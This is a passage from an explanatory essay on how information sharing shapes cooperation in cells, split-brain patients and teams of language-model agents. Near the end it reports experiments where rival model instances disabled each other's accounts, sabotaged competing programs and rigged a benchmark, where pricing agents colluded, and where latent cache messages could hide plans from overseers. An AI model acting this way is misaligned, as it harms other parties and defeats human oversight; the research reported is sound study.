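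Gap junctions can balance sharing signals with keeping cells separate because they respond to voltage and other signals, so a tissue can open some and close others. On Levin's account, a cell remains a separate agent only to the extent that it limits what flows in from its neighbours. Some limits on what cells share therefore make the whole more capable, as specialised modules can in evolved networks.

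### Kinship, descent from one cell and policing

Evolutionary biologists usually explain cooperation among cells without reference to gap junctions. Their starting point is a rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. A gene that makes its carrier help others tends to spread if

r·b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness, which measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the same gene. Costs and benefits here are numbers of offspring. The cells of a body descend from one fertilised egg, so r is close to 1. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but copies of its genes can get there through the eggs or sperm that it helps to protect.

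The condition for coupled cells has the same form. With benefit b and cost c, helping a coupled neighbour pays if s·b > (1 − s)·c. Dividing by 1 − s gives

(s / (1 − s)) · b > c

so s/(1 − s) takes the place of relatedness. If two cells share everything equally, this ratio is 1, the same as for genetically identical cells. Seeing cells help each other therefore cannot reveal whether coupling or kinship is responsible. But the two work on different timescales. Coupling changes what happens to a cell within minutes or hours, while relatedness affects which genes become common over generations.

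Growing each body from a single cell keeps its cells closely related. Some mutations that arise as a body grows produce cells that exploit the rest. If such a mutation gets into an egg, every cell in the next body will carry it, so the exploiting cells can exploit only each other. By contrast, when microbes form a group by gathering separate cells, different strains can end up together, and some exploit the others.

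*Games of multicellularity* (2016) models groups in which cells play games such as the prisoner's dilemma with one another before producing single cells again. Gao, Traulsen and Pichugin (2019), in *Interacting cells driving the evolution of multicellular life cycles*, asked which life cycles would evolve in the first place. In their model, groups contain two types of cell, and a cell can switch type at random when it divides. For each kind of interaction between the types, they looked for the life cycle that made the population grow fastest. In the vast majority of cases, the group either broke up into single cells or split into two equal or nearly equal clusters. Natural selection might therefore favour a single-cell stage because it speeds up growth, and its protection against cheats could be a by-product.

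Relatedness can evolve. Tudge, Jackson and colleagues (2015) modelled assortment, the tendency of cooperators to interact with other cooperators. Selection favoured more assortment only while the population contained both cooperators and non-cooperators. But when individuals faced several dilemmas at once, assortment could keep rising until it resolved even the prisoner's dilemma.

Bodies also police their cells. Immune cells destroy some abnormal cells, and many damaged cells self-destruct. UBC Biomedical Engineering's *New study reveals how cell competition helps human embryos thrive* suggests that competition among an embryo's cells may be an important source of their cooperation. Unlike coupling through gap junctions, policing can act on a cell that has already disconnected from its neighbors.

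The evolutionary account also explains why cells keep their channels open. A lineage of cells that disconnects and multiplies may do well within one body, but it almost always dies with that body, whereas genes that build and maintain the connections can be passed on for millions of years. Levin presents his view as complementary to evolutionary explanations, and he gives kinship a role by citing a proposal that multicellular life began when cells surrounded themselves with their own descendants, because a cell's own copies are its most predictable neighbours.

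### Observations that could separate the two accounts

Gap junctions may simply be one way that related cells have evolved to cooperate. To find out whether coupling contributes anything that kinship doesn't, researchers need cells that are coupled but unrelated, or related but not coupled.

White blood cells share the body's genes but spend much of their lives travelling separately through the blood. Kinship is nearly all that connects them to other cells, although they do respond to chemical signals. They still defend the body, sometimes dying in the process, so cells can cooperate without being continuously coupled.

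Testing coupling between unrelated cells would be more informative. An experimenter could mix two genetically different strains in one tissue and compare groups with open and blocked gap junctions. If Levin is right, the strains should exploit each other less as soon as the channels open. On the evolutionary account, this reduction in exploitation should erode over many generations, as selection favours strains that take more than they give or that close their channels.

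Neighbouring colonies of the star sea squirt can join their blood vessels, and stem cells from one colony sometimes take over the other's reproductive organs. A shared bloodstream evidently doesn't prevent exploitation. But it is a looser connection than a gap junction, because what travels in the blood still reaches each cell from outside.

The tadpole experiments would also be more decisive if they held the voltage of the oncogene-carrying cells steady and varied only their gap junctions, because changing a cell's voltage alters both its internal chemistry and the signals it exchanges. If contact restrains those cells, they should form fewer tumours when the channels are open. In the 2015 experiments, where voltage could spread between cells, opening more channels led to more tumours.

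## Patients whose brain hemispheres have been disconnected

Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the largest bundle of nerve fibres between the left and right hemispheres of the brain. It has about 200 million fibres, according to *Qualitative and quantitative analysis of the callosal projections*. The cut keeps seizures that begin in one hemisphere from spreading to the other, but it also removes the main channel through which the hemispheres share information. The patient keeps the same body and nearly all the same memories. If people act as one agent because their hemispheres share information, patients should no longer act as one after the operation.

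In the 1940s, the neurologist Akelaitis examined patients after the operation and found very little wrong with them. The philosopher Schechter (2018), in *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, gives two likely reasons. The surgeon had probably left some of the fibres uncut, and Akelaitis tested each patient as a whole instead of one hemisphere at a time.

### What each hemisphere could see, say and do

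Roger Sperry, a brain researcher at Caltech, started with cats and monkeys. Cutting the corpus callosum alone had little visible effect on them, because each eye still sent signals to both hemispheres. His student Ronald Myers therefore also cut the crossing where the optic nerves exchange fibres, so that each eye served only one hemisphere. An animal could then learn to choose an O over an X with its left eye open and the opposite with its right eye open, and neither lesson interfered with the other.

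Bill Jenkins had the operation in 1962, and Sperry's student Michael Gazzaniga and the neurosurgeon Joseph Bogen began testing him. Surgeons have no medical reason to cut the optic crossing in people, so to reach only one hemisphere, experimenters ask the patient to stare at a point and then flash pictures to one side of it. Pictures to the left of the point go to the right hemisphere, which also mainly controls the left hand. Pictures to the right go to the left hemisphere, which mainly controls the right hand and, in most people, speech.

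In one of Sperry's experiments, a dollar sign appeared on the left and a question mark on the right. The patient said he had seen only a question mark. He then closed his eyes and used his left hand to draw what he had seen, and he drew a dollar sign. When the experimenter asked what he had drawn, he said without hesitation that it was a question mark. He corrected himself as soon as he opened his eyes, because the drawing was now visible to both hemispheres.

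Jenkins's first test shows that, without the connection, a patient as a whole could do worse than one of his parts alone. A psychologist asked Jenkins to arrange coloured blocks to match a pattern, using both hands as usual, and he scored zero. When Bogen had him use only his left hand, he did well. The right hemisphere is usually better at such puzzles, so the right hand had presumably been interfering.

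### Explanations from the hemisphere that speaks

Patients often gave confident reasons for actions that the speaking hemisphere had not started. In a well-known test, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient's left hemisphere a picture of a chicken's claw and his right hemisphere a picture of a snowy scene. He then picked matching cards, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

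Bekir, Hopf and colleagues describe a similar case in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025). A patient they call TJ tried the block puzzle with her right hand and could not even form a square. She said something was wrong with her vision. Then she switched to her left hand and quickly completed most of the patterns.

Gazzaniga attributes such explanations to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere, which fits new information into a story that makes sense. The patients' explanations made their behaviour sound more unified than it was, though they weren't lying. A composite agent's own account of its reasons is therefore weak evidence that its parts share them.

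### How often the hands disagreed

Outside the laboratory, most patients seemed ordinary. They reported feeling unchanged, and their friends and families agreed that they were doing well.

The exceptions were most striking just after surgery. Some patients could not get their hands to work together, or said that the left hand would not do what they wanted. Schechter writes that this acute phase lasted "days or weeks or months". Some kept having trouble with the left hand afterwards. It might undo buttons the right hand was fastening, push away a paper the patient was trying to read, or take things off a supermarket shelf that the patient did not intend to buy.

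Schechter says that patients often complained of such trouble, but nobody knows how often it happened. In *Split-Brain*, a review by researchers on different sides of the debate, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) note that nobody has systematically observed the patients' everyday behaviour in much detail. So the claim that they act normally rests largely on what patients and their families said, and the patients' accounts came mainly from the hemisphere that can talk.

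### Two patients who could answer with either hand

In the classic account, a patient can respond to something on the left only with the left hand. Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged this in *Split brain: Divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They gave two patients with a completely severed corpus callosum five variations on one task, according to the British Psychological Society. The patients had to locate or identify a shape or picture on one side of a screen, or compare two on opposite sides. They answered by pointing or speaking.

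Like earlier patients, both patients failed to compare the two sides. But they always noticed when something appeared, wherever it was, and they recognized its location, orientation and identity well above chance. They did equally well whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were highly confident of what they had seen.

The side a picture appeared on did matter. De Haan and colleagues report that one patient was better at matching pictures to each other on the left and at matching pictures to words on the right, again whether he answered with either hand or by voice. Each hemisphere seemed to contribute its own skills. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception without creating two conscious perceivers.

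This challenges two leading theories of consciousness, one of which is integrated information theory. *Conscious unity, split perception* (Oxford University Press, 2017) summarises both as holding that a brain produces one conscious agent only while its parts exchange massive amounts of information. But a system can behave coherently whether it contains one consciousness or two, so the important question for coherence is how an answer reached a hand or a voice that should not have had access to it.

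### Ways around the cut

Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, offer three explanations that don't require a single mind.

In cross-cueing, a movement started by one hemisphere gives information to the other, as the first controller's shifts did in Witsenhausen's problem. A patient might trace the letters C-A-T with his left hand on the back of his right, where the left hemisphere can feel them. After years of practice, the cue might be a twitch of the eyes or face that no observer notices.

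A patient known as LB could name any number from 2 to 9 flashed on his left, but larger numbers took him longer. He admitted that he counted silently until one of them "stood out". When LB and another patient had only two possible numbers to choose from, they answered 200 to 300 milliseconds later if the number was on the left. A choice between two equally likely numbers carries one bit of information, so if the delay was the time the information took to reach the other hemisphere, it crossed at roughly 3 to 5 bits per second. Pinto has guessed that the hemispheres exchange perhaps 1 bit per second, according to Neuroscience News' *Split Brain Does Not Lead to Split Consciousness*. Neither figure measures everything that crosses between the hemispheres, but both suggest that a very slow channel is enough for naming the number if the patient already knows the possible answers.

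The same hemisphere may also control both hands, at least for simple pointing. In a patient called JW, the two hemispheres apparently took turns controlling the left hand. When one hemisphere received the word "bow" and the other "arrow", the hand drew a bow and arrow, as it would have if he had combined the words in his mind. But when the words were "hot" and "dog", the hand drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, and never a sausage in a bun, which suggests that the words were combined only on paper.

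Finally, some information can cross between the hemispheres through deeper parts of the brain, which the surgery leaves intact. Patients can tell whether two line segments on opposite sides of the visual field would meet if extended, although most can't compare two shapes shown on opposite sides. Jeffrey Holtzman and colleagues found in 1981 that both sides of the visual field remain available for directing attention after the operation. They suggested that this might explain why the hemispheres don't constantly compete for control.

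Pinto and colleagues replied that cueing should take time, and that their patients pointed about equally fast with either hand. Volz and colleagues answered that years of practice could make cueing fast, that one hemisphere might control both hands, and that Pinto's group had not reported how long the spoken answers took. Volz and colleagues also say that when the picture and the response belonged to different hemispheres, the patient could report the picture's location but not its identity, whereas Pinto and colleagues claim above-chance recognition of both.

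The critics also have positive evidence of separation. In a 1994 study, patients found a target among other shapes about twice as fast when the shapes were divided between the two sides of the visual field as when they were all on one side. People with an intact corpus callosum were no faster when the shapes were divided. The patients' hemispheres seem to have searched in parallel, so the disconnection helped them on this task.

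De Haan and colleagues propose a more direct test. A patient would silently choose one of four options by imagining something specific, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers picking at random would agree only about a quarter of the time. But hemispheres with decades of shared habits might both favour the same option, so frequent agreement would not prove there was only one chooser.

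### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues tested three patients with a fully severed corpus callosum and a fourth, BT, who had about a centimetre left at the back. According to UC Santa Barbara, where several of the researchers work, the surgeon had meant to cut everything but stopped because an artery was becoming congested. The remaining fibres are in a region that anatomists associate with vision, so the researchers expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the others, but he passed them all.

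| Correct answers | BT (about 1 cm left) | NR (none left) | TJ (none left) | LJ (none left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating a touch with the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locating a touch with the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Counting fingers shown on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Counting fingers shown on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | – |
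| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

Some of these numbers are too small to be strong evidence. BT named only one more left-hand object than NR, yet the study counts BT as connected and NR as disconnected. The touch results are much clearer, especially for TJ, who had 30 attempts with the other hand and did no better than guessing.

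Brain scans support the same conclusion. Santander, Bekir and colleagues compared activity in the two hemispheres of resting patients in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. According to PsyPost's *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*, the study included four patients with complete cuts, two with partial cuts and 100 healthy adults. Activity remained widely coordinated in the patients with partial cuts, but complete cuts disrupted it throughout the brain.

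Bekir and colleagues interpret their results as replicating the classic findings and as evidence against Pinto's view. Three of the four people who wrote the 2018 criticism of Pinto also worked on this study. The study used different tests from Pinto's, so it doesn't show that his two patients failed to do what he reported.

Unity evidently doesn't decline in proportion to the number of fibres cut. There may be a threshold number of intact fibres, and BT may have been just above it. The time since surgery could also matter. Surgeons had left similar remnants in a few earlier patients, some of whom had trouble with particular tasks when researchers tested them within six months of surgery. Researchers first tested BT almost six years after his surgery, and nobody knows how he would have done earlier. His brain may have begun to send information about touch and language through fibres that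 used to carry visual information.

A centimetre of the corpus callosum is also a fairly wide channel by most standards. Even if it held only a twentieth of the original fibres, that would be 10 million. So BT's case shows that most of the channel can be lost, but not the minimum needed.

Bekir and colleagues note that people born without a corpus callosum often show none of the usual signs of disconnection. *Intact Bilateral Resting-State Networks in the Absence of the Corpus Callosum* found normal coordination between the hemispheres in eight such adults. A brain that develops without a corpus callosum can apparently build on other connections, but an adult brain may not be able to do so after a sudden cut.

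### What a shared body and history can replace

The classic experiments produce their effects by blocking routes through which both hemispheres get the same information in daily life. A patient who can move his eyes can bring whatever is on his left into view of both hemispheres. Both also receive sound from each ear and can watch what either hand is doing. Schechter argues that these indirect exchanges contribute more to the patients' unified behaviour than direct connections inside the brain do. In her view each patient has two minds but is one person, partly because neither mind can tell itself apart from the other.

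Shared surroundings can make the hemispheres look connected in brain scans. An abstract presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2024) reports that after a complete cut, activity in the visual areas on the two sides was still somewhat coordinated when patients had their eyes open, but not when they closed them. Both sides may have been responding to the same room.

Shared history also helps the hemispheres act together. Before surgery, they were connected for years while the patient learned to dress, cook and greet people. Afterwards, both can follow the same routines without exchanging a plan, much as Witsenhausen's controllers could rely on rules they received in advance. NR solved the block puzzle with either hand despite having no corpus callosum. His family said he had regularly practised similar tasks, so perhaps both hemispheres had learned to do them.

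These substitutes work best for familiar tasks with few possible answers. They fail when the task requires combining two new and detailed pieces of information, such as two pictures on opposite sides of a screen. Patients may also not notice the failure. In *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient called DDC was very poor at matching pictures across the midline but was very confident in his answers. When the task forced him to work slowly, one step at a time, he could combine the two sides.

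### Hemispheres with little to fight over

Split-brain patients are good evidence that parts with compatible goals can act as one with very little direct communication. They reveal much less about parts with conflicting goals, because the hemispheres share a body. Neither can eat while the other goes hungry, and both face the punishment if the left hand steals.

This common fate also makes simple signals trustworthy. A patient called Joe played a guessing game between his hemispheres. His right hemisphere received a digit, he guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down until he named the right one. With ten possible digits, four guesses are always enough. De Haan and colleagues caution that Joe may have known the digit all along but struggled to say it. If two hemispheres were playing, though, the method worked because the one that knew the answer had no reason to mislead the other,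 whereas even a perfect channel would not have stopped Ajinomoto from misleading the lysine cartel.

When a patient's left hand unbuttons a shirt, the movement could come from a separate plan or from a habit carried out at the wrong moment. Sperry's animals come closer to a real conflict, because experimenters had rewarded one hemisphere for choosing the O and the other for choosing the X. But the animals learned with one eye open at a time, so the two hemispheres did not have to agree on a letter.

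## Teams of language-model agents with shared or separate context

A language model works from what it learned in training and from its context, the text currently available to it. To build a team, developers run several instances, often of the same model, and give each its own context. The instances can message each other, edit a shared file or read from a common memory. Unlike a surgeon dividing a brain, developers can also give each instance its own goal.

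Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of agents that the AI company built from its Claude models. When a user asks a question, a lead agent writes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts the context off at 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The lead agent then creates three to five subagents, each with a written task and a separate context. The subagents search the web in parallel and return condensed findings, which the lead agent combines into an answer. At the time, the subagents could not coordinate with each other, and the lead agent could not redirect them while they worked.

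Early versions of Anthropic's system wasted much of the subagents' effort. When told only to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. To fix this, Anthropic had the lead agent write more detailed tasks, so the subagents had more information before they began working separately.

### When a team is more than one agent

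In *Are multi-LLM-agent systems a thing?* (2024), Yoav Goldberg argues that many so-called teams are really one agent with several functions. He counts a model instance as a separate agent only if it has private state that the others can't observe, and that state persists between calls and affects what the instance does later.

Suppose a coding agent asks a search agent for some documentation, and later for more. If the search agent starts with a blank history each time, the coding agent is using it much like a calculator. If the search agent remembers the first request, it can respond to "find more like the second one", and Goldberg would call it an agent in its own right. Whether it passes this test doesn't depend on whether the two agents use different models or have different skills.

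Each of Anthropic's subagents chooses its own searches in pursuit of a goal, which is enough to make it part of a composite agent, even though the subagents seem to fail the test because the lead agent creates new ones when it needs more research.

Goldberg also says that an agent whose state is open to the others can count as part of them. On his criterion, complete sharing makes a team one agent by definition, but it doesn't guarantee that this agent is coherent. Maud, for example, still hits snooze in the morning even though she has access to everything she knew at bedtime.

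### A bird that crashes in mid-air

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Walden Yan (2025) of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, imagines asking a team of agents to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. One subagent builds the pipes and background, and another builds the bird. If each sees only its own subtask, the first may produce scenery that belongs in Super Mario. Showing both subagents the original request helps, but their visual styles may still clash because neither can see what the other is doing.

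The same thing can happen with details that nobody thinks to mention. Suppose the screen is 600 pixels high. The first instance measures height from the top and leaves a gap between 200 and 300 pixels, while the second measures from the bottom. When the player steers the bird to the middle of the gap, 250 pixels from the top, the second instance's code reports a height of 350. The first instance's code compares 350 with the gap and registers a crash, although the bird is inside the gap.

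Each piece of code works by itself, and both instances are working toward the same game. The pieces fail only in combination, as when Witsenhausen's controllers each follow a different one of two equally good plans. A one-sentence message could have prevented the crash, but an instance can report a choice only after identifying it as a choice. Yan therefore recommends that agents share full records of their actions, not just messages, and that developers normally use a single agent with one continuous context. His essay offers reasoning and examples but no measurements.

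### Comparing teams with single agents

A day after Yan's essay, Anthropic reported that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 had outperformed a single Opus 4 by 90.2 percent on an internal test of research tasks. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

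The team also read far more text. Anthropic estimates that single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and that teams use about 15 times as many. On a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variation in performance, so much of the team's advantage may come from using more tokens. Anthropic also considers teams poorly suited to work where every agent needs the same context, including most coding, so it agrees with Yan more than the two titles suggest.

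In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and teams the same tools, prompts and computing budget. An expanded version from 2026 covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with nine models from three companies. The single agent keeps everything in one continuous memory. Team members divide the work and either don't communicate, report to a central orchestrator, debate one another, or both report and debate. Two of the six kinds of task, financial analysis and crafting items in the game Minecraft, gave opposite results.

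| Arrangement | Turns per task | Average success | Financial analysis | Crafting in Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 46.6% | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Team without communication | 11.4 | 37.0% | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Team with an orchestrator | 27.7 | 46.3% | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Team that debates | 26.1 | 47.7% | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Team with both | 44.3 | 45.2% | 60.4% | 34.6% |

Among the teams, communication raised average success from 37 percent to between 45 and 48 percent, which fits the idea that sharing information helps parts work together. But the teams with the most elaborate communication did no better than other communicating teams, and the single agent did about as well in far fewer turns.

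The financial tasks suit a team because one agent can study regulatory news while another reads company filings. In crafting, each step depends on earlier ones. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the item. A team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third craft the item. Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average, and they tended to do worse where the single agent succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues ran only 20 examples per combination for two of the six kinds of task, so individual comparisons there are imprecise.

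### Four agents that each know something different

A team differs from a single agent in how the work is divided as well as in who knows what, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of information. A test in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to doing so. Four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all share favour the worse option, but each agent also knows something the others don't.

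Suppose four agents all know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each agent sees three points for Ann and one for Ben, but together they have three for Ann and four for Ben. The agents share a goal, can say whatever they like, and have nothing to gain by lying.

After discussion, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85 percent of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Anthropic ran 400 trials per model, so chance can't explain a gap this large.

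This is good evidence that pooling facts in one context can achieve what open discussion does not. In a discussion, an agent has to realise that its private fact matters, and the others have to take that fact seriously when it contradicts what they all believe. Splitting up the facts hurt Mythos 5 much less than the other models, so the advantage of shared context over messages may shrink as models get better at talking to each other.

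Models also differ in how they use a common workspace. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game in 12 hours, with a shared forum and code repository. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents edited the same files, but their changes often conflicted, and the agents abandoned many of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, mainly because each kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both edited the same files and completed most of their changes, though their games, like all the others, were bad.

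### When sharing makes a team worse

A team can spread mistakes through the channels it uses to share knowledge. Kim and colleagues measured how often small errors accumulated until a calculation was more than 5 percent off. The rate was 21 to 24 percent at baseline. It rose to 26.4 percent in teams that combined an orchestrator with direct contact between members, where one agent's rounding errors passed into another's work. It fell to 18.3 percent in teams with only an orchestrator, which checked results before using them. Whether sharing adds or removes errors seems to depend on whether anyone checks a result before passing it on.

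Isolating agents from one another also introduces errors. Kim and colleagues report that teams without communication amplify errors 17.2 times, but this figure is an estimate of extra work based on the agents' logs. They put the amplification for teams at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times when it is measured by the share of tasks that fail.

An agent can protect itself from bad information if its sources overlap. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a listener used reports from four scouts to make decisions, such as which of two routes to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the listener. The scout's false reports would eventually contradict honest ones, much as two cartel members' sales reports can expose a secret price cut. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62 percent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 percent.

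Even accurate context can make an agent perform worse. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now has one agent write code and another review it. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58 percent of them severe. The arrangement works best when the reviewer has seen none of the coder's context. After hours of work, that context is full of old commands and abandoned ideas, and models make worse decisions as their contexts grow. A reviewer that starts without it also hasn't read the user's instructions, so it may question an insecure design that the user asked for. The coder then uses its fuller context to decide which comments to act on.

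These are a company's figures for its own product, and Yan gives none for a reviewer that shares the coder's context, so the size of the benefit is unclear. He still advises against letting several agents write code in parallel, but now recommends letting other agents contribute ideas while only one makes changes.

Copies of one model also tend to make similar choices before they exchange any information. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on an early version of the game project, 18 named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". When it asked a group of agents to make impressive things, over half built compilers or ray tracers, which render images by simulating light. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to each other. Different contexts may be such a team's main source of different ideas, and making the contexts alike could remove it.

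But agents can also use communication to become less alike. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source projects for security flaws and gave them a forum where they could coordinate. The agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. The team of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the areas the independent agents were told to search. Within those areas, the two methods found a similar number per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so coordination may have helped mainly by leading the team to search different places.

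### Sharing internal state instead of text

When agents communicate in text, the sender must write its message one token at a time, and the receiver must process it from the beginning. Researchers are trying to avoid this work by copying the sender's working memory to the receiver.

Each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token. The model uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value to supply the token's content. It stores both in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Two copies of the same model can use each other's caches directly, but a cache generally has to be converted before a different model can use it.

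Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network to do the translating. For each layer n of the receiver, the network F combines the receiver's cache C with the sender's cache S and adds the result to what the receiver already had:

new Cₙ = Cₙ + Fₙ(Cₙ, Sₙ)

The network also learns which layers to leave alone, and the two models don't change. In one pairing of very small models, the receiver alone averaged 37.0 percent on four multiple-choice tests. It averaged 42.6 percent with a text message from the sender and 48.0 percent with the sender's cache. On one of the tests, using the cache also cut the time per question from 1.6 seconds to 0.45 seconds, because the sender no longer had to write anything.

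Most of this gain may not come from better communication. When Fu and colleagues used a copy of the receiver as the sender, so that both models had the same knowledge, the average still rose to 46.4 percent. The sender's different knowledge therefore accounts for only about 1.5 of the 11 points gained. They also trained the translator on 500,000 examples, whereas the models that exchanged text got no extra training. Training the receiver alone gave only 41.5 percent, so the extra pass through a second model does seem to help.

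Other methods avoid this training. *Think Before You Speak* (Khare, 2026) blends the two caches in fixed proportions. This raised accuracy by up to 8.6 percentage points over the receiver alone, and the receiver began its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than when the models communicated through text.

In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) have agents both reason and share information without text. Four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver. Each copy feeds its final layer's output back in as its next input, without choosing a word, and then passes its cache to the next copy. Only the solver writes text. Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6 percent higher than single models and teams that use text, with 71 to 84 percent fewer output tokens and answers about four times faster. The accuracy gains vary. On easy science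 questions, where teams using text already scored between 96 and 99 percent, the method changed the score by +2.2, −0.3 and +0.4 points for three sizes of model.

An agent needs less of another agent's cache when both have the same input than when it relies on the other's observations. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, divided a model's cache into 288 groups and erased some of them before passing the rest to a copy of the model. When the copy was also given the question, it solved 88.3 percent of school maths problems with 10 groups, compared with 91.7 percent with the whole cache. Without the question, its accuracy was still low with 150 groups.

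Chen and colleagues then trained a translator to preserve as much of the cache as possible. For receivers that couldn't see the question, it beat both text and the earlier Cache-to-Cache method in 33 of 36 combinations of task and model pair. In another test, two agents each read private documents and passed their caches to a third, which had its own documents and had to answer a question. The third agent did better with the caches than with text from the other two, and also better than when it read all the documents itself. Chen and colleagues had trained the translator for this task, which may explain part of the improvement.

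### Messages that people cannot read

When agents communicate in text, anyone who reads the logs can follow at least what they told each other. In Zou and colleagues' system, the planner, critic and refiner leave no messages to read. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar team of four in which the cache grows as it passes from one agent to the next, and only the last agent produces language. The agents in such teams become more transparent to one another but harder for outsiders to read. Fu and colleagues list the absence of explicit text as a possible gain for privacy. It would hide a medical record from an eavesdropper, but also a harmful plan from an overseer.

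Developers may be able to recover some of what they lose when agents exchange internal state instead of text. *Draft-KV* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct text from the internal messages. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) mentions a hybrid of text and internal state, designed to leave people more control than a purely internal exchange. A reconstruction could still omit something that influences the receiving agent. Written messages can also be incomplete, since an agent can leave out the real reason for its answer.

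Direct exchange may also make it harder for agents to judge one another. A text message can carry its sender's name, so the receiver can learn to distrust a sender that lies. In the Cache-to-Cache method, the sender's contribution becomes part of the receiver's own memory and carries no mark of its origin, like calcium that has crossed a gap junction between cells. Fu and colleagues found cases where the sender misunderstood a question and led the receiver to a wrong answer. Experiments could test whether a model can learn to recognise and discount a bad contribution.

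### Better teamwork without a common goal

In nearly all these tests, the agents had the same goal from the start, so a higher score shows better coordination but is little evidence of whether sharing information makes goals converge. Anthropic also tested conflicting goals by telling three instances of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. It ran this test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

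The instances had identical training, but their instructions made them rivals. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their code as a rival's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one instance locking out the others or with no resolution. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one instance had locked out the others.

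In several of the Mythos 5 runs, the instances agreed to test which language produced the fastest program, and the losers gave up their assignments. Beforehand, the instance working in Rust had looked for a measure that would seem neutral but favour Rust. As with the deposits in the Filipino wives' accounts, we can't tell from the finished program alone whether the instances bargained or one forced the others out.

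Anthropic's experiment varied the model but not how much the instances knew about each other. A direct test of the information argument would use one model throughout and let the instances read each other's instructions from the start in only half the runs. If the instances that could read them settled sooner but still steered the contest toward their own languages, sharing instructions would have improved their bargaining without changing their goals.

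A pricing game run by Anthropic illustrates the same distinction. Groups of three to eight agents sold goods, each agent instructed to maximise its own profit. Agents that shared a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. In both cases, each agent was still working for its own profit, like the members of the lysine cartel.

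## Evolved networks and language models as they become more capable

If barriers between a system's parts make it perform worse, anything that improves the system should tend to remove them. Simulated evolution is a good way to test this because researchers can inspect every connection in a network over tens of thousands of generations. Two such experiments seem to have opposite results. In one, networks became more integrated as they got better at a task, while in the other, networks did better when they evolved separate modules.

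### Finding the next door

In *Integrated Information Increases with Fitness in the Evolution of Animats*, Edlund, Chaumont and colleagues (2011) evolved controllers for animats, simple simulated creatures that had to cross a maze. The maze is a row of parallel walls, each with one door at a random position. While an animat stands in a door, one of its sensors indicates whether the next door is to the right. The signal stops when the animat steps through, so the controller can use it only by storing it until the next wall.

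Each controller had 12 units that could be on or off: six sensors, four internal units that could store information, and two units that moved the animat. Edlund and colleagues started with 300 random controllers. Those that got furthest through the maze left the most offspring, and random mutations changed the offspring's connections. The researchers repeated this for 50,000 generations, with a new maze every 100, and ran the experiment 64 times.

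To measure how much the units depended on one another, they calculated integrated information. This quantity, which is also used in theories of consciousness, measures how far a network is more than a collection of separate parts. It is the information the whole network's state gives about its state one step later, minus the information each part's state gives about that part's own next state. The result depends on how one divides the network, so the measure uses the division whose parts depend on each other least.

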